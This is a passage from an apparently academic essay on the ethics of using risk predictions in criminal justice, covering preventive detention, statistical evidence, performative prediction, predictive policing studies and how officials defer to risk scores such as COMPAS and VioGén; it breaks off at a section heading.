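Preventing Daniel's assault does not require claiming that he deserves to suffer. Health officials confine travellers who may carry a dangerous infection, although the travellers have done nothing wrong and many are not infected. If a 10 per cent chance of carrying a deadly disease can justify a fortnight's confinement, a 30 per cent chance of seriously injuring someone might seem to justify it too.

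Ferdinand Schoeman was an early source of the comparison between preventive detention and quarantine. In *On Incapacitating the Dangerous* (1981), he sets out arguments for and against civil preventive detention, meaning detention without a criminal conviction, and identifies conditions under which it might be legitimate. In *Is Preventive Detention Morally Worse than Quarantine?* (2019), Douglas discusses people whom the state keeps locked up because they are dangerous, after they have served the punishment they deserve. He observes that both practices restrict where people go and whom they meet, and that the people confined do not deserve it. He rejects six attempts to show that preventive detention is always worse than quarantine.

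Gregg Caruso, who thinks that nobody deserves punishment, would base all of criminal justice on the comparison with quarantine. He discusses the objection that his model could lead the state to detain people with psychopathy as soon as it judged them a serious threat. Doctors often diagnose psychopathy in very young people, so the policy would lock up children who had hurt nobody. The same objection applies to any risk score that relies on facts about childhood.

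The usual reply to the comparison is that an infection spreads whatever its carrier decides, whereas an assault requires a decision. Morse (1999) argues in *Neither Desert nor Disease* that the state has no warrant to confine innocent people who are responsible for their actions. His title refers to the two accepted grounds for confinement. A convicted burglar deserves it, and a patient whose illness makes him dangerous and unable to control himself may need it. Daniel fits neither description. *The Preventive State*, a Law & Liberty review of a book by the legal scholar Michael Corrado, describes a similar principle, that the state may control responsible people only through punishment and the threat of it.

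On this view Daniel is entitled to a presumption of harmlessness, which means officials must treat him as someone who will obey the law until he does something that shows otherwise. The presumption of innocence concerns whether someone has already committed a crime. A court could be certain that Daniel had committed no crime and still wonder whether he would commit one.

The difference between infections and decisions is less clear-cut than it looks, because quarantine does not rely on people's choices either. A careful traveller could choose to stay at home, but officials may still order him to do so because some travellers will not. However, the traveller might infect someone despite his best efforts, whereas Daniel will not commit an assault by accident. Quarantine also ends when the incubation period is over, while a man whom the city detains because he is young and poor might be held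 until he is middle-aged.

### How a person can lose the presumption

Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, argues that a person convicted of a serious enough crime can lose the right to have officials presume that he will obey the law, just as a thief can lose his liberty for a time. The state may then detain him after his ordinary sentence if he is still dangerous. Walen treats losing the presumption as part of the punishment, so the loss has to be proportionate to the crime. His theory gives the state no such power over Daniel, who has no convictions, or over a defendant awaiting trial for a first offence.

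Ferzan's theory allows the state to act earlier. She starts from two cases of self-defence. In one, a man points a gun at someone and says he will kill them. The victim may shoot first, even though the gunman might have missed or changed his mind. The gunman chose to present himself as a threat, so he has given up his right to complain if the victim believes him and shoots.

In the other case, which she takes from Robert Nozick, a man is trapped at the bottom of a well and his enemy pushes an innocent person down the shaft. The falling person will land on the trapped man, kill him and survive. Philosophers disagree about whether the trapped man may destroy the falling person with his ray gun. The falling person has done nothing to lose any rights, so if the trapped man may fire, the reason is that nobody can fairly ask him to value the other person's life above his own.

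Ferzan thinks the state may restrict people only if they intend to cause harm, or are willing to risk it without justification, and have done something to carry out that intention. A fact-finder would have to establish both, and an agency could then supervise the person closely enough to stop that particular crime. The intervention would be based on what the person had chosen to do, not on "mere predictions" about him.

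A risk score cannot meet this test. A man who has bought a gun and written out his former wife's daily movements has begun something that the police can interrupt. Daniel's score shows only that people like him often cause injuries. A pending charge does not make a bail defendant like the man with the gun either. If the police arrested him for a burglary last month, he may have committed it, but it was not a step towards the robbery that a score predicts for next month.

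In *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, Ferzan explains why she wants a separate system for such cases. Criminal law deals with people who have committed crimes, and civil commitment deals with the mentally ill. Because the state has little power over dangerous people who fit neither category, legislators have stretched the criminal law to cover earlier and earlier preparations for crime, even though they deserve little or no punishment.

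The legal scholar Andrew Ashworth worries that governments can escape the presumption of innocence by calling a restriction civil. Ferzan answers that criminal courts have never been the only bodies that judge wrongdoing. American prosecutors, for example, may leave a securities fraud to the financial regulator. But she accepts that a separate system needs strong safeguards, and she tentatively favours requiring proof beyond a reasonable doubt. That standard makes sense in her system because a court can prove that a man had a plan and acted on it, whereas no evidence about Daniel's score could prove that he will injure someone.

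### Why a high probability may not be enough

Philosophers of law have long debated whether statistics alone can prove guilt. In one common example, 100 prisoners are exercising in a yard. Ninety-nine attack and kill a guard while the other stands aside. A camera films the attack, but nobody can make out any faces. A prosecutor charges one of the prisoners, about whom nothing else is known. He is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, but most people think that a court should not convict him. The same reasoning would allow it to convict all 100, knowing that one of them was innocent.

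A prediction's uncertainty is only part of the problem, because the kind of evidence behind it also matters. Kaiserman gives the example of a murder that only Alan or Beatrice could have committed. It would be wrong to convict Alan on the grounds that men committed 95 per cent of past murders, but a court might convict him on the word of an eyewitness who is right 90 per cent of the time.

Judith Jarvis Thomson's explanation, in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986), is that a court needs evidence with an appropriate causal connection to what the defendant did. The eyewitness remembers seeing Alan because Alan was there. The figure of 99 in 100 has no such connection to any particular prisoner, so a court that relied on it would be right only by luck.

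A crime that has not happened cannot have caused any evidence. The philosopher Roy Sorensen concludes that a guilty verdict can never come before the crime, because the crime has to help cause the verdict. Kaiserman thinks this is too strict. Suppose a witness heard a woman say she intended to kill someone, and the victim died the next day. The killing did not cause the witness's memory, but the woman's intention caused both the remark and the killing, and a court may rely on the testimony.

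Kaiserman's point means that a causal test would not exclude every prediction. If Daniel had threatened a named person, his intention could explain both the threat and a later attack. Missed court dates are less clear. The same disorganised life may cause a man to miss one hearing in March and another in June, but he may have missed the first because his bus broke down. His age is a weaker case still, since most people his age injure nobody. A risk score combines all these kinds of facts into one number, so a judge who sees only the number cannot tell how much each kind contributed.

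David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher gave another explanation in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). They call evidence sensitive if it would probably have been different had the defendant been innocent. If Alan had not been there, the witness would probably not have named him. But the prosecutor's figure could still have been 99 in 100 if the charged prisoner had stood aside and another prisoner had been guilty instead. A risk score is insensitive in the same way. COMPAS gave Borden a risk score of 8, and that score would have been the same whether or not she was going to reoffend.

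They thought courts should care about sensitivity because it affects how people behave, not for its own sake. A prisoner who knows that the court will convict on statistics gains nothing by standing aside, because the court will put the probability of his guilt at 99 per cent whatever he does. If the court relies on witnesses, standing aside makes a conviction much less likely.

The objections to convicting people on statistical evidence may not apply to preventive measures. A court that convicts a man of killing the guard may be wrong about what he did, whereas a preventive order requires only a finding that he is dangerous, and statistics are a good way to show that. Few people think health officials wrong a traveller when they quarantine him because of the flight he took, even if they have no evidence about him in particular.

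The argument about incentives does carry over when the feared harm would be someone's choice. The PSA, for instance, counts a defendant's youth, which good behaviour can't change, as well as recent missed hearings, which he can avoid in future. Obeying the law protects people if the city detains them only for taking steps towards a crime, but not if it detains them for facts they can't change. Ferzan's requirement of an act therefore answers the problem of the prisoners as well as the question of forfeiture, because a person who never starts to carry out a plan is safe from detention.

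### A score that is 99 per cent reliable

A defender of prediction might say that these difficulties will disappear as systems improve, but testing that claim requires a definition of "99 per cent reliable". If only 100 of 10,000 people are dangerous, and a system classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly, half of the people it flags will still be harmless. For 99 per cent of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only 1 of the 9,900 harmless people.

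Suppose someone has built the better system, and it predicts killings. Daniel is one of 100 people it flags, 99 of whom will kill someone within a year if nobody intervenes. The objection that most flagged people are harmless no longer applies. The threshold formula would release Daniel only if detaining a harmless person were more than 99 times as bad as failing to prevent a killing.

The prisoners example still applies, because the chance of guilt there was also 99 per cent. The case against punishing Daniel also still applies, and the seriousness of the crime makes it stronger. Kaiserman considers the objection that anyone able to prepunish a person could hold him a little longer and prevent the crime. As long as Ben might do that, he doesn't know that Algy will speed. Kaiserman answers that locking Algy up for life to stop him speeding would be out of all proportion, so Ben may decide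 to let it happen. But a city could not reasonably decide to let 99 people die. It should prevent the killings, and then there would be none to punish. So prepunishment can only make sense for offences minor enough to tolerate.

Walen's theory does not allow restricting Daniel, because he has still done nothing to forfeit the presumption of harmlessness. Ferzan's allows it only if Daniel has a plan and has acted on it. But Ferzan's case of the well suggests a different ground for restricting him. If he stays free, there is a 99 percent chance that somebody will die, and it is hard to see how the city could fairly ask that person to bear the risk so that Daniel can keep his liberty.

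If the harm is this grave and this likely, restricting him seems justified for the same reason quarantine is. The city would then owe him what it owes a traveller who may be infected, including decent conditions and no suggestion that he is a criminal.

Even so, the city cannot choose a restriction from the score alone, because the score estimates only the risk if the city does nothing. If the city could prevent the killing by moving Daniel away from a man he is feuding with, locking Daniel up would be wrong even though the forecast was excellent.

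### Conditions for preventive measures

Writers who disagree about who may be restricted agree on many of the conditions for a legitimate restriction. In *A consensual theory of punishment*, Nino classes both quarantine and punishment as burdens that states impose by force. He writes that people rarely object to protecting society in this way, as long as it meets some minimum conditions, since it harms some members of society to spare it greater harm. *Replacement as a Problem for Justification of Preventative Detention* reports Don Scheid's much stricter conditions for indefinite detention, which include a danger on the scale of "mega-terrorism", a reasonable standard of proof and a thorough investigation.

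Necessity means that officials must try milder measures first if these would work. A bail court, for example, should try a text message reminder before a curfew, and a curfew before detention. The harm must also be serious enough to justify the burden, which rules out detaining people to prevent shoplifting.

Review matters because people change. In Ferzan's system, officials would reconsider supervision at fixed times and end it once they found that the person no longer had the harmful intention. Recalculating the same risk score would be a poor review, since an old conviction stays on the record however much the person has changed. A detained person also has little chance to show that he would behave well outside. Officials could loosen the restrictions in stages and see how he behaves.

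The comparison with quarantine implies that when a person bears a burden for everyone else's safety, and not for any wrong, everyone else should share that burden by compensating them. Ferzan reports the legal scholar Carl-Friedrich Stuckenberg's view that detention before trial can be compatible with the presumption of innocence if it is not punitive, if it could equally apply to an innocent person, and if the state compensates anyone a court later acquits.

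Paying compensation would also show officials the cost of their threshold, which otherwise falls on the people they detain. In the earlier example of a rare harm, the test flagged 1,070 people, of whom 80 were dangerous. If a county detained all 1,070 for 30 days and paid each one $150 a day, it would spend about $4.8 million, or $60,000 for each dangerous person, before paying for the jail.

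## Does deciding by prediction express a wish for control, and does it make people less free?

Even if a county met all of these conditions and paid the people it detained, critics might still say that it scores people in order to control them. They often add that treating people according to a forecast makes them less free. Evidence for one of these complaints is not evidence for the other. Officials who want to control a neighbourhood might use risk scores to hand out summer jobs, which would give its teenagers more options. Others might want only to protect children, but use scores in a way that keeps a family under suspicion for years.

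### Prediction as a form of power

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argues in her book *Prophecy* (2026) that predictions are "often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge", a line Martin Cohen quotes in a critical review, The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026). "It will rain tomorrow" sounds like a statement of fact, but on her view facts belong to the present and the past, so a statement about the future is at best an educated guess. Many forecasts, she told Warburton in *The best books on Prophecy*, are closer to "veiled commands". Someone who announces that there will be no jobs for computer scientists is in effect telling students to study something else. Unlike the weather, people can hear a forecast and change what they do, so anyone with enough authority can present a guess as a fact and help to bring about the future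 they want.

Much of Véliz's evidence is historical. *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common* tells the story of Louis XI of France, whose astrologer correctly predicted a woman's death. Suspecting murder, the king told his servants to throw the man out of a window when he gave a signal. But first he asked when the astrologer would die. The astrologer replied that he would die three days before the king, and the king never gave the signal. The Roman emperor Augustus used astrology to dignify his rise. According to the blogger onepercentrule in *Prophecy*, a review of the book, Augustus then banned private consultations with astrologers in 11 CE, as well as questions about anyone's death.

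*The Power of Prophecy from Apollo to AI*, a book excerpt published by Literary Hub, describes Alexander of Abonoteichus, who sold prophecies in the second century through a snake that seemed to talk. An assistant spoke through a tube hidden in the wall. When one of his prophecies turned out to be wrong, Alexander destroyed the record and wrote a better one.

Véliz's account of statistics bears more directly on the courts. In the podcast *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), she argues that bureaucrats promoted statistics largely to justify themselves, because they had neither divine right nor votes behind them and numbers looked impartial. She thinks algorithms now serve the same purpose for people who want to say that a decision was not theirs.

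These stories show that people have used predictions to gain power, but not that prediction usually serves that purpose. Alexander's customers could not check his record, whereas anyone with the court files can check a published risk-scoring tool. Véliz tells McBrien that a person cannot argue against a prediction because nobody can verify or falsify it. This is right about a single defendant, since a score of 30 per cent is consistent with whatever he does. But if police arrest 600 of 1,000 people who scored 30 per cent, the scores were too low. Her point is strongest for people in jail, because nobody will see what they would have done if released.

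Cohen objects that some statements about the future are true, for example that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. He adds that Véliz relies on statistics when she explains why most books hardly sell. *¿Es la IA el nuevo oráculo de Delfos?* (El Español, 2026) describes her claim that tools based on science leave the underlying issue unchanged as her riskiest step. The critics are right on this point. Courts also act on uncertain beliefs about the past, such as a witness's memory, so calling a forecast a guess isn't enough to reject it. A calibrated score deserves different treatment from an astrologer's guess because it has a record of being right about as often as its stated probabilities imply.

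The claim about motive also has to allow for people who want a forecast for good reasons. The blogger onepercentrule, who admires the book, mentions a parent waiting in an emergency room and a woman wondering whether the man beside her will become dangerous. A child-protection worker who scores a report usually wants to know whether a child is about to be hurt. Véliz accepts that forecasts can be sincere, but says even sincere ones can become "power moves" because they change the world. This makes her claim easier to defend, but changes it from a claim about why people make forecasts to one about what forecasts do.

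People object to control that mainly benefits the controller or that nobody has to answer for, but hardly anyone minds controlling a father to stop him from beating his son. Three questions from Véliz's *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced* (2026) can help identify objectionable control: who is making a prediction, who gains if people believe it, and what the evidence is. She has technology executives in mind, but the questions also apply to risk scores. Northpointe sold COMPAS and kept the formula secret. Judges and officials gain some protection from criticism because they can point to a score. The PSA is more reassuring, since a foundation paid for it and published the points.

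Véliz also argues, in a passage that Ethics Unwrapped quotes, that if nobody were trying to predict people's lives, there would be less interest in watching them and so in controlling them. Her argument fits companies that collect all the data they can in the hope that it will predict something, but it fits the PSA poorly, because the tool uses nine facts that the courts already had.

### Institutions that manage risk

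An institution can aim at control even if nobody who works there particularly wants it. In "The New Penology" (1992), the legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon argued that American prisons and probation offices were moving away from concerns about guilt and reform, and were instead sorting offenders into groups by dangerousness and managing each group as efficiently as possible. In one of their examples, officials had once seen a parolee's return to prison as a failure, but came to see it as a sign that the system was catching risky people.

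*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) connects this change to the design of the tools. Risk assessments in the 1970s came to rely on facts such as age and criminal record, which predict reoffending well but no programme can alter. An official might use a score made from such facts to decide against releasing someone, but would learn almost nothing from it about what would help him. Barabas and colleagues note that imprisonment rose sharply over the same period. That is weak evidence against the tools, because legislators were lengthening sentences then too. More recently, Kentucky has used its score to let court staff release people without a judge, and the judges in the Utah trial released more defendants when they saw the PSA. Similar tools have therefore served both harsher and milder policies.

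Antoinette Rouvroy, a Belgian legal philosopher, worries about a less visible form of control, which she calls algorithmic governmentality. In her account, governments and companies collect traces of what people do, build profiles from them and adjust people's surroundings before they act, without trying to persuade or threaten anyone. A driver can obey a speed limit, break it or challenge it in court, but he has nothing to disobey if his car cannot exceed the limit. Similarly, a city might use a score to leave Daniel, the 19-year-old with a 30 per cent risk of seriously injuring someone, off a list for apprenticeships. The city would not have forbidden him anything, and he might never learn that the list existed. Rouvroy's description fits secret screening of this kind much better than it fits bail decisions, because a defendant who is denied bail knows that he is in jail and can appeal.

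Véliz goes further and treats accuracy itself as a warning sign. She says that forecasts of human behaviour improve because someone is determining the behaviour. Her extreme case is a person in jail, whose location tomorrow is easy to predict. Hannah Arendt had made a related argument in *The Human Condition* (1958). In her view, every birth brings someone new into the world who may do what nobody expected. Other people then respond in their own ways, so even the person who acts cannot know where the act will lead. Statistics describe the habits of large numbers of people and treat an unusual act as a deviation. Arendt worried less that theories reducing people to predictable behaviour were false than that they could come true, if people stopped acting and merely behaved.

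But people are also predictable for reasons that have nothing to do with control. If a reliable friend has promised to meet a train, anyone who knows her can be nearly certain that she will be on the platform, and this makes her no less free. Arendt herself saw promises as the remedy for the unpredictability of action. An accurate forecast of what someone will do therefore proves little until it is clear whether it is accurate because of a decision they made, like the friend's promise, or because of a constraint, like a prisoner's locked door.

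### From a forecast to a lost option

Suppose an analyst writes Daniel's score on a card and locks it in a drawer. Daniel can still take the same jobs, move to another town, or walk away from a fight. The forecast has removed none of his options, even if it is extremely accurate.

A person starts to lose options when someone acts on a prediction about him. The city might detain him or impose a curfew, and an employer might turn him down. One refusal does limited damage as long as other employers make up their own minds. If he applies to ten, and each independently has an even chance of refusing him, the chance that all ten refuse is about 1 in 1,000. If all ten use the same screening program, and it has an even chance of rejecting him, the chance is 1 in 2. In the podcast *Prophecy*, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss an applicant whom an algorithm rates as unemployable. Because employers use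 much the same algorithm, he can't find work anywhere. The company that used it can then cite his unemployment as evidence that the algorithm was right.

A forecast can also affect someone just because they believe it. A student whose teacher tells her she will fail may stop trying. But people don't always do what is predicted. Before their 1971 boxing match, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be no contest, and Véliz thinks this made Frazier, who won, fight harder.

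### Forecasts that come true because people act on them

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues gave the name "performative prediction" to cases in which a prediction changes the outcome it predicts. Such predictions can make themselves false or make themselves true. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the idea, gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can turn out wrong because drivers avoid the road. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) points out that a forecast of how ill a patient is affects the treatment and so the chance of survival.

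Refusing someone an opportunity can raise their risk score, as a small example shows. Two counties offer job placements to similar groups of young men leaving jail. Within a year, police rearrest 30 per cent of the men who get a placement and 50 per cent of those who don't. Both counties refuse a placement to anyone who scores above 40 per cent, because they want to spend the money on men who are likely to succeed. County A's system initially scores the men at 30 per cent. County B bought a system fitted to records from a harsher place, and it initially scores them at 45 per cent.

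| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the first year | 30% | 45% |
| Do the men get placements? | Yes | No |
| New arrest within a year | 30% | 50% |
| Score in the second year, after refitting to local records | 30% | 50% |

From the second year on, both systems are perfectly calibrated, so an auditor who compared scores with arrests would find nothing wrong in either county, though County B has 20 more arrests for every 100 men. County B's officials could cite those arrests as proof that they were right not to waste placements on these men.

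Each county mistakenly uses one number for two different risks. In every county, the men's risk is 50 per cent without a placement and 30 per cent with one. County B could discover this by choosing some of the men it would normally refuse by lottery, giving them placements, and comparing their results with those of the rest. Until it does, its own records contain no evidence that a placement would have helped.

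Economists have long worried about such effects. According to the 2023 history, Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory, thought they made economic forecasting impossible, because an authoritative forecast would change the economy it described. Three later scholars replied that a forecaster can, in principle, find a forecast that remains right after everyone has reacted to it. Their argument assumes only that a small change in the forecast leads to a small change in the outcome.

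The counties' cut-off at 40 per cent breaks this assumption, but a gradual policy would satisfy it. Suppose a county gives placements to fewer men as the score rises, so that at a score of *p* a share of 1 − *p* get one. The share with a new arrest is then

0.3 × (1 − *p*) + 0.5 × *p* = 0.3 + 0.2*p*.

The forecast is correct when *p* = 0.3 + 0.2*p*, which gives *p* = 0.375. If the county forecasts 37.5 per cent, it gives placements to 62.5 per cent of the men, and 37.5 per cent of all the men are arrested again. The forecast is correct, but if every man had a placement, 30 per cent would be arrested again.

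Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, no matter how the predictions affect people, but that these accurate predictions are often undesirable. This matters for replacing judges because the case for a formula usually begins with its accuracy, and a formula can be accurate partly because of the damage its use does.

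Such a loop could plausibly arise in bail decisions. Barabas and colleagues cite a finding by Gupta and colleagues that high bail, which often keeps people in jail until trial, increases reoffending in the long run. If a high score leads a judge to set high bail, and the defendant loses his job and flat during months in jail, his next score will be higher and may well be correct.

### Predictive policing in Oakland

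The best-known study of a feedback loop concerns predictions about places rather than people. PredPol, an American company, sold software that forecasts which small squares of a city will have crime the next day, so that police can patrol them more. Police data could create a loop. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but the police have recorded 60 cases in one and 40 in the other. If they patrol only the district with more cases and find 10 more there each month, the records after six months will show 120 cases against 40. The first district's share of recorded crime will have risen from 60 to 75 per cent, although the amount of dealing has not changed.

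In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested how far this might go in Oakland, California. They compared the city's 2010 drug arrests with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national survey. Survey answers do not depend on where police patrol, though people may lie in them. Estimated drug use was spread across the city, but arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and along International Boulevard, where more residents were poor and non-white. The American Mathematical Society quotes Lum and Isaac's figure that these neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records to see where it would have sent officers on each day of 2011. It mostly chose places where police were already making arrests. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about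 twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

In a second simulation, Lum and Isaac added recorded crimes in the squares the algorithm had chosen, as if the additional patrols had found them. The algorithm then rated those squares as even riskier.

Lum and Isaac's study was a simulation, and The Markup (2021) points out that it did not use any of PredPol's actual predictions. PredPol told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it does not forecast drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good but partial reply. People report a stolen car whether or not there are patrols nearby, so records of car theft depend much less on where officers spend their time. Lum and Isaac's result applies most clearly to crimes that police discover by looking for them.

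The Markup later obtained 5.9 million real PredPol predictions for 38 American cities and counties, and found that the software sent officers more often to neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. Crime reports may also have been more common in those neighbourhoods, so the finding doesn't establish that a feedback loop caused the pattern.

A randomised trial in Los Angeles provides more direct evidence. Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasik and George Mohler reported in 2018 that officers had patrolled areas chosen by the algorithm on some days and by police analysts on others, and that each ethnic group's share of arrests did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol, which is a reason for caution, though random assignment makes the result harder to bias. The trial compared the algorithm only with analysts who worked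 from similar police records. If the analysts' choices were already part of a feedback loop, the algorithm's could be too, even though it did no worse.

The simulation shows that a feedback loop is possible when police records are the only source of data, but nobody has yet measured how large the loop is in a working police force. The case is stronger for decisions about individuals, where a trial can compare people who got a chance with people who did not.

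### Being managed and being addressed

Someone might dislike being scored even if he lost nothing by it. P. F. Strawson's lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) helps to explain why. Strawson observed that people normally respond to one another with attitudes such as gratitude, resentment and forgiveness, which make sense only towards someone who can answer for what he does. They can also take what he called the objective attitude and see a person as someone to manage, treat, cure or train, as parents do with small children and nurses do with a patient in a psychotic episode. Strawson noted that if your attitude towards a man is wholly objective, you may fight him but you cannot quarrel with him.

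Suppose Daniel is thinking of taking revenge on a man who cheated him. If he tells his cousin, she can argue with him, lose her temper or make him promise to leave the man alone. In each case she assumes that he might listen. An official who sees only that Daniel is 19, unemployed and 30 per cent likely to injure someone can decide how many evenings to keep him indoors, but has nothing in the score to argue with him about. Daniel could fairly complain that the official is treating him as something to forecast, although he can listen to reasons.

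Strawson thought it was sometimes acceptable to take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults as an aid to policy. If a road engineer expects a few drivers in every hundred to run a red light and builds a roundabout for that reason, the engineer insults nobody. Véliz draws a similar line when she tells Green that predictions about populations are acceptable, for instance in public health, but that anyone who predicts an individual's future and acts on the prediction is passing a verdict on that person.

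Her distinction is hard to maintain. Daniel's score is itself a fact about a population, because it describes people like him. Hospitals also have good reason to predict which individual patient is developing sepsis, and the patient would be foolish to object. A better question is whether the person has a chance to respond before the institution acts against him. A sepsis patient loses nothing by being treated as a body for an hour, but a defendant loses something if a court decides his case by a score before anyone has asked him where he plans to live.

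The complaint can also be put in terms of autonomy, the capacity to run one's life by one's own values. In *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham ask whether the people subject to a system could reasonably endorse it. The answer depends partly on how reliable the system is, how much is at stake, and whether it judges people on things they are responsible for.

Their opening case is that of Eric Loomis, whom police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested in 2013 after a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part, saying he had got into the car afterwards, and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including fleeing from a traffic officer. Before sentencing, the judge received a COMPAS report that rated him high risk for pretrial offending, any reoffending and violent reoffending. The inputs to COMPAS include employment, housing, criminal associates and age at first arrest. No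 one can change his age at first arrest. Loomis might have been able to change some of the other inputs, but the formula was secret, so he could not find out how much each one counted. A person who cannot tell what would lower his score can't take the score into account when he decides how to live.

This test allows some predictions. The PSA counts both a defendant's missed hearings, which he can avoid, and his age, which he can't change, so he could reasonably accept some of its points and reject others.

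Rubel and colleagues also describe "agency laundering", in which someone avoids responsibility for a decision by attributing it to a technology. This is close to Véliz's complaint about officials who blame the algorithm, but it does not require a desire for power, since a judge could do it just because they were tired and wanted to go home.

### What defenders of prediction can reply

The most important reply is that harm also takes away freedom. A woman whose former partner has threatened her may change her job, stop going out after dark and move away from her friends. If he attacks her, she may lose far more. A court that respects his freedom by refusing to act on a forecast of violence leaves her freedom unprotected.

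Concern for freedom therefore can't settle the matter unless we count the people affected. Suppose that a year of evening curfews for 100 people with Daniel's score would cut the number who seriously injure someone from 30 to 20. Ten people would escape a serious injury, and 100 would lose their evenings, including 70 who wouldn't have seriously injured anyone. A person who cared only about freedom could reasonably support the curfews. If the curfews cut the number only from 30 to 29, the same person should oppose them.

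Daniel's defenders can answer that the city itself would be taking his freedom, whereas someone else takes the victim's. This is a good reason to demand strong evidence before the city acts, but the victim's loss still matters. His defenders can also point out that protecting the victim does not always require restricting Daniel. A better lock or a place in a refuge may be enough, though it would be unfair if the threatened woman always had to be the one to move.

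Another reply is that institutions can share a forecast with the person at risk. A support worker who thinks a man has become dangerous can tell his partner how likely an attack is and let her decide what to do. This gives her more control over her life, the opposite of what Véliz fears. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions a similar use of forecasts in medicine, where doctors estimate a patient's risk of a disease in time to prevent it.

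Whether prediction makes people less free depends a great deal on how officials share the forecast. Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* describes Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man in Chicago. The city's police used an algorithm to list people at risk of involvement in violence, and the list included McDaniel although he had no record of violent crime. He found out when an officer came to his home unannounced and warned him not to commit any more crimes. The Verge reported in 2021 that neighbours then suspected him of helping the police, and that gunmen had since shot him twice. McDaniel blames the visit. One man's story cannot establish the cause, but such a warning could plausibly produce the violence that the list predicted.

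Véliz advises people to treat predictions as "invitations for defiance". To defy a forecast, Daniel would need to know that it exists and what it is based on, and have some means of proving it wrong. A youth worker could tell him that most injuries caused by young men like him happen in fights after drinking, and offer him a place on an evening course. If 100 people got this offer and only 18 of them injured someone, the forecast of 30 would look inaccurate, even though it had helped prevent injuries. For this reason *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) calls accuracy a "paradoxical notion" when predictions lead to interventions. An agency that judges its analysts only by how often their forecasts come true gives them a reason not to tell people about those forecasts.

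Barabas and colleagues take this idea furthest. They argue that the long debate over accuracy and bias has distracted people from the proper purpose of risk assessment, lowering risk. They say that even at a bail hearing the court is deciding how to intervene in someone's life, so it should ask which conditions of release would help that person stay out of trouble.

"Interventions over Predictions" (Barabas et al., 2018) argues that researchers should stop using regression and machine learning to forecast individual crimes and look for the causes of crime instead. Regression can show that unemployed men are more likely to be arrested again, but not that a job would help. Perhaps heavy drinking makes men lose their jobs and also gets them into fights. A job placement would then do little for them, while treatment for drinking might do a lot. To find out which explanation is right, researchers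 need causal inference, a set of methods for estimating what an intervention changes, or a trial that offers placements at random.

Designers moved partly towards the causal approach in the 1980s, when they began to add facts that a programme could change, such as employment and drug use. Barabas and colleagues report that many of these facts predicted reoffending less well than age and criminal record did. A county that buys the most accurate tool may therefore get the one that is least useful for helping people. But the causal approach can't replace prediction entirely. A court with ten treatment places and fifty defendants still has to predict what treatment would do for each of them in order to choose who gets a place.

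Predictions made to help people can also be used to control them. In the Loomis case, the judge ordered a presentence report on the defendant's background. The report included Northpointe's warning that the purpose of COMPAS is to identify offenders who could benefit from intervention, yet the judge had the risk ratings available when sentencing Loomis. Barabas and colleagues cite other cases in which judges referred at sentencing to scores meant for planning probation. A man who tells an interviewer about his heroin habit because he wants treatment may then get a longer sentence because he admitted it, so a county that wants honest answers has to keep them out of the sentencing file.

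## Does a person who is shown the prediction still decide for themselves?

Most institutions show the score to an official and rely on that person to decide. This answers several objections to replacement, because an official can listen to the defendant, notice facts that the records omit and be held responsible for the result. But the arrangement only works if the official weighs the case. A police officer who accepts every score on her screen has let the system decide, even though her name is on the form.

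### What a rate of agreement shows

Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. In the version The New York Times described in 2024, an officer answered 35 yes-or-no questions, and the system graded the risk of further violence on five levels from negligible to extreme. The grade determined how much protection the woman got. Officers could raise it but not lower it, and they left it unchanged about 95 per cent of the time. In January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband beat her with a piece of a broken shoe rack. VioGén graded her risk as low, the police accepted the grade, and seven weeks later he stabbed her to death.

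A rate of 95 per cent looks like obedience, but it may not be. Officers supply the answers, so an officer's own alarm can affect the grade. Many cases may also be ones where any officer would have chosen the same grade unaided. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, offer a simple model that separates these possibilities. If an official would have made the recommended decision anyway, the recommendation changes nothing. If not, the official gives way with probability *J*. When *a* is the share of cases in which the official would have agreed anyway,

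rate of agreement = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *J*.

Spanish officers keep VioGén's grade in 95 per cent of cases. If they would have chosen that grade unaided equally often, *J* is 0 and the system has no influence on them. If they would have chosen it in only 70 per cent of cases, *J* is about 0.83, meaning that they give up five of every six disagreements. It is impossible to tell which is true without knowing what officers would do without the grade. Trials that withhold the score in some cases measure what people decide without it. If no judge moved away from the score after seeing it, *J* was about 0.19 in the Dane County trial and 0.10 in the Utah one.

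A person who defers to a prediction may still be using their own judgement, just as a doctor does when she learns something from a blood test and changes her diagnosis. Deference is worrying when an official would have accepted a wrong score just as readily.

### Kentucky's judges

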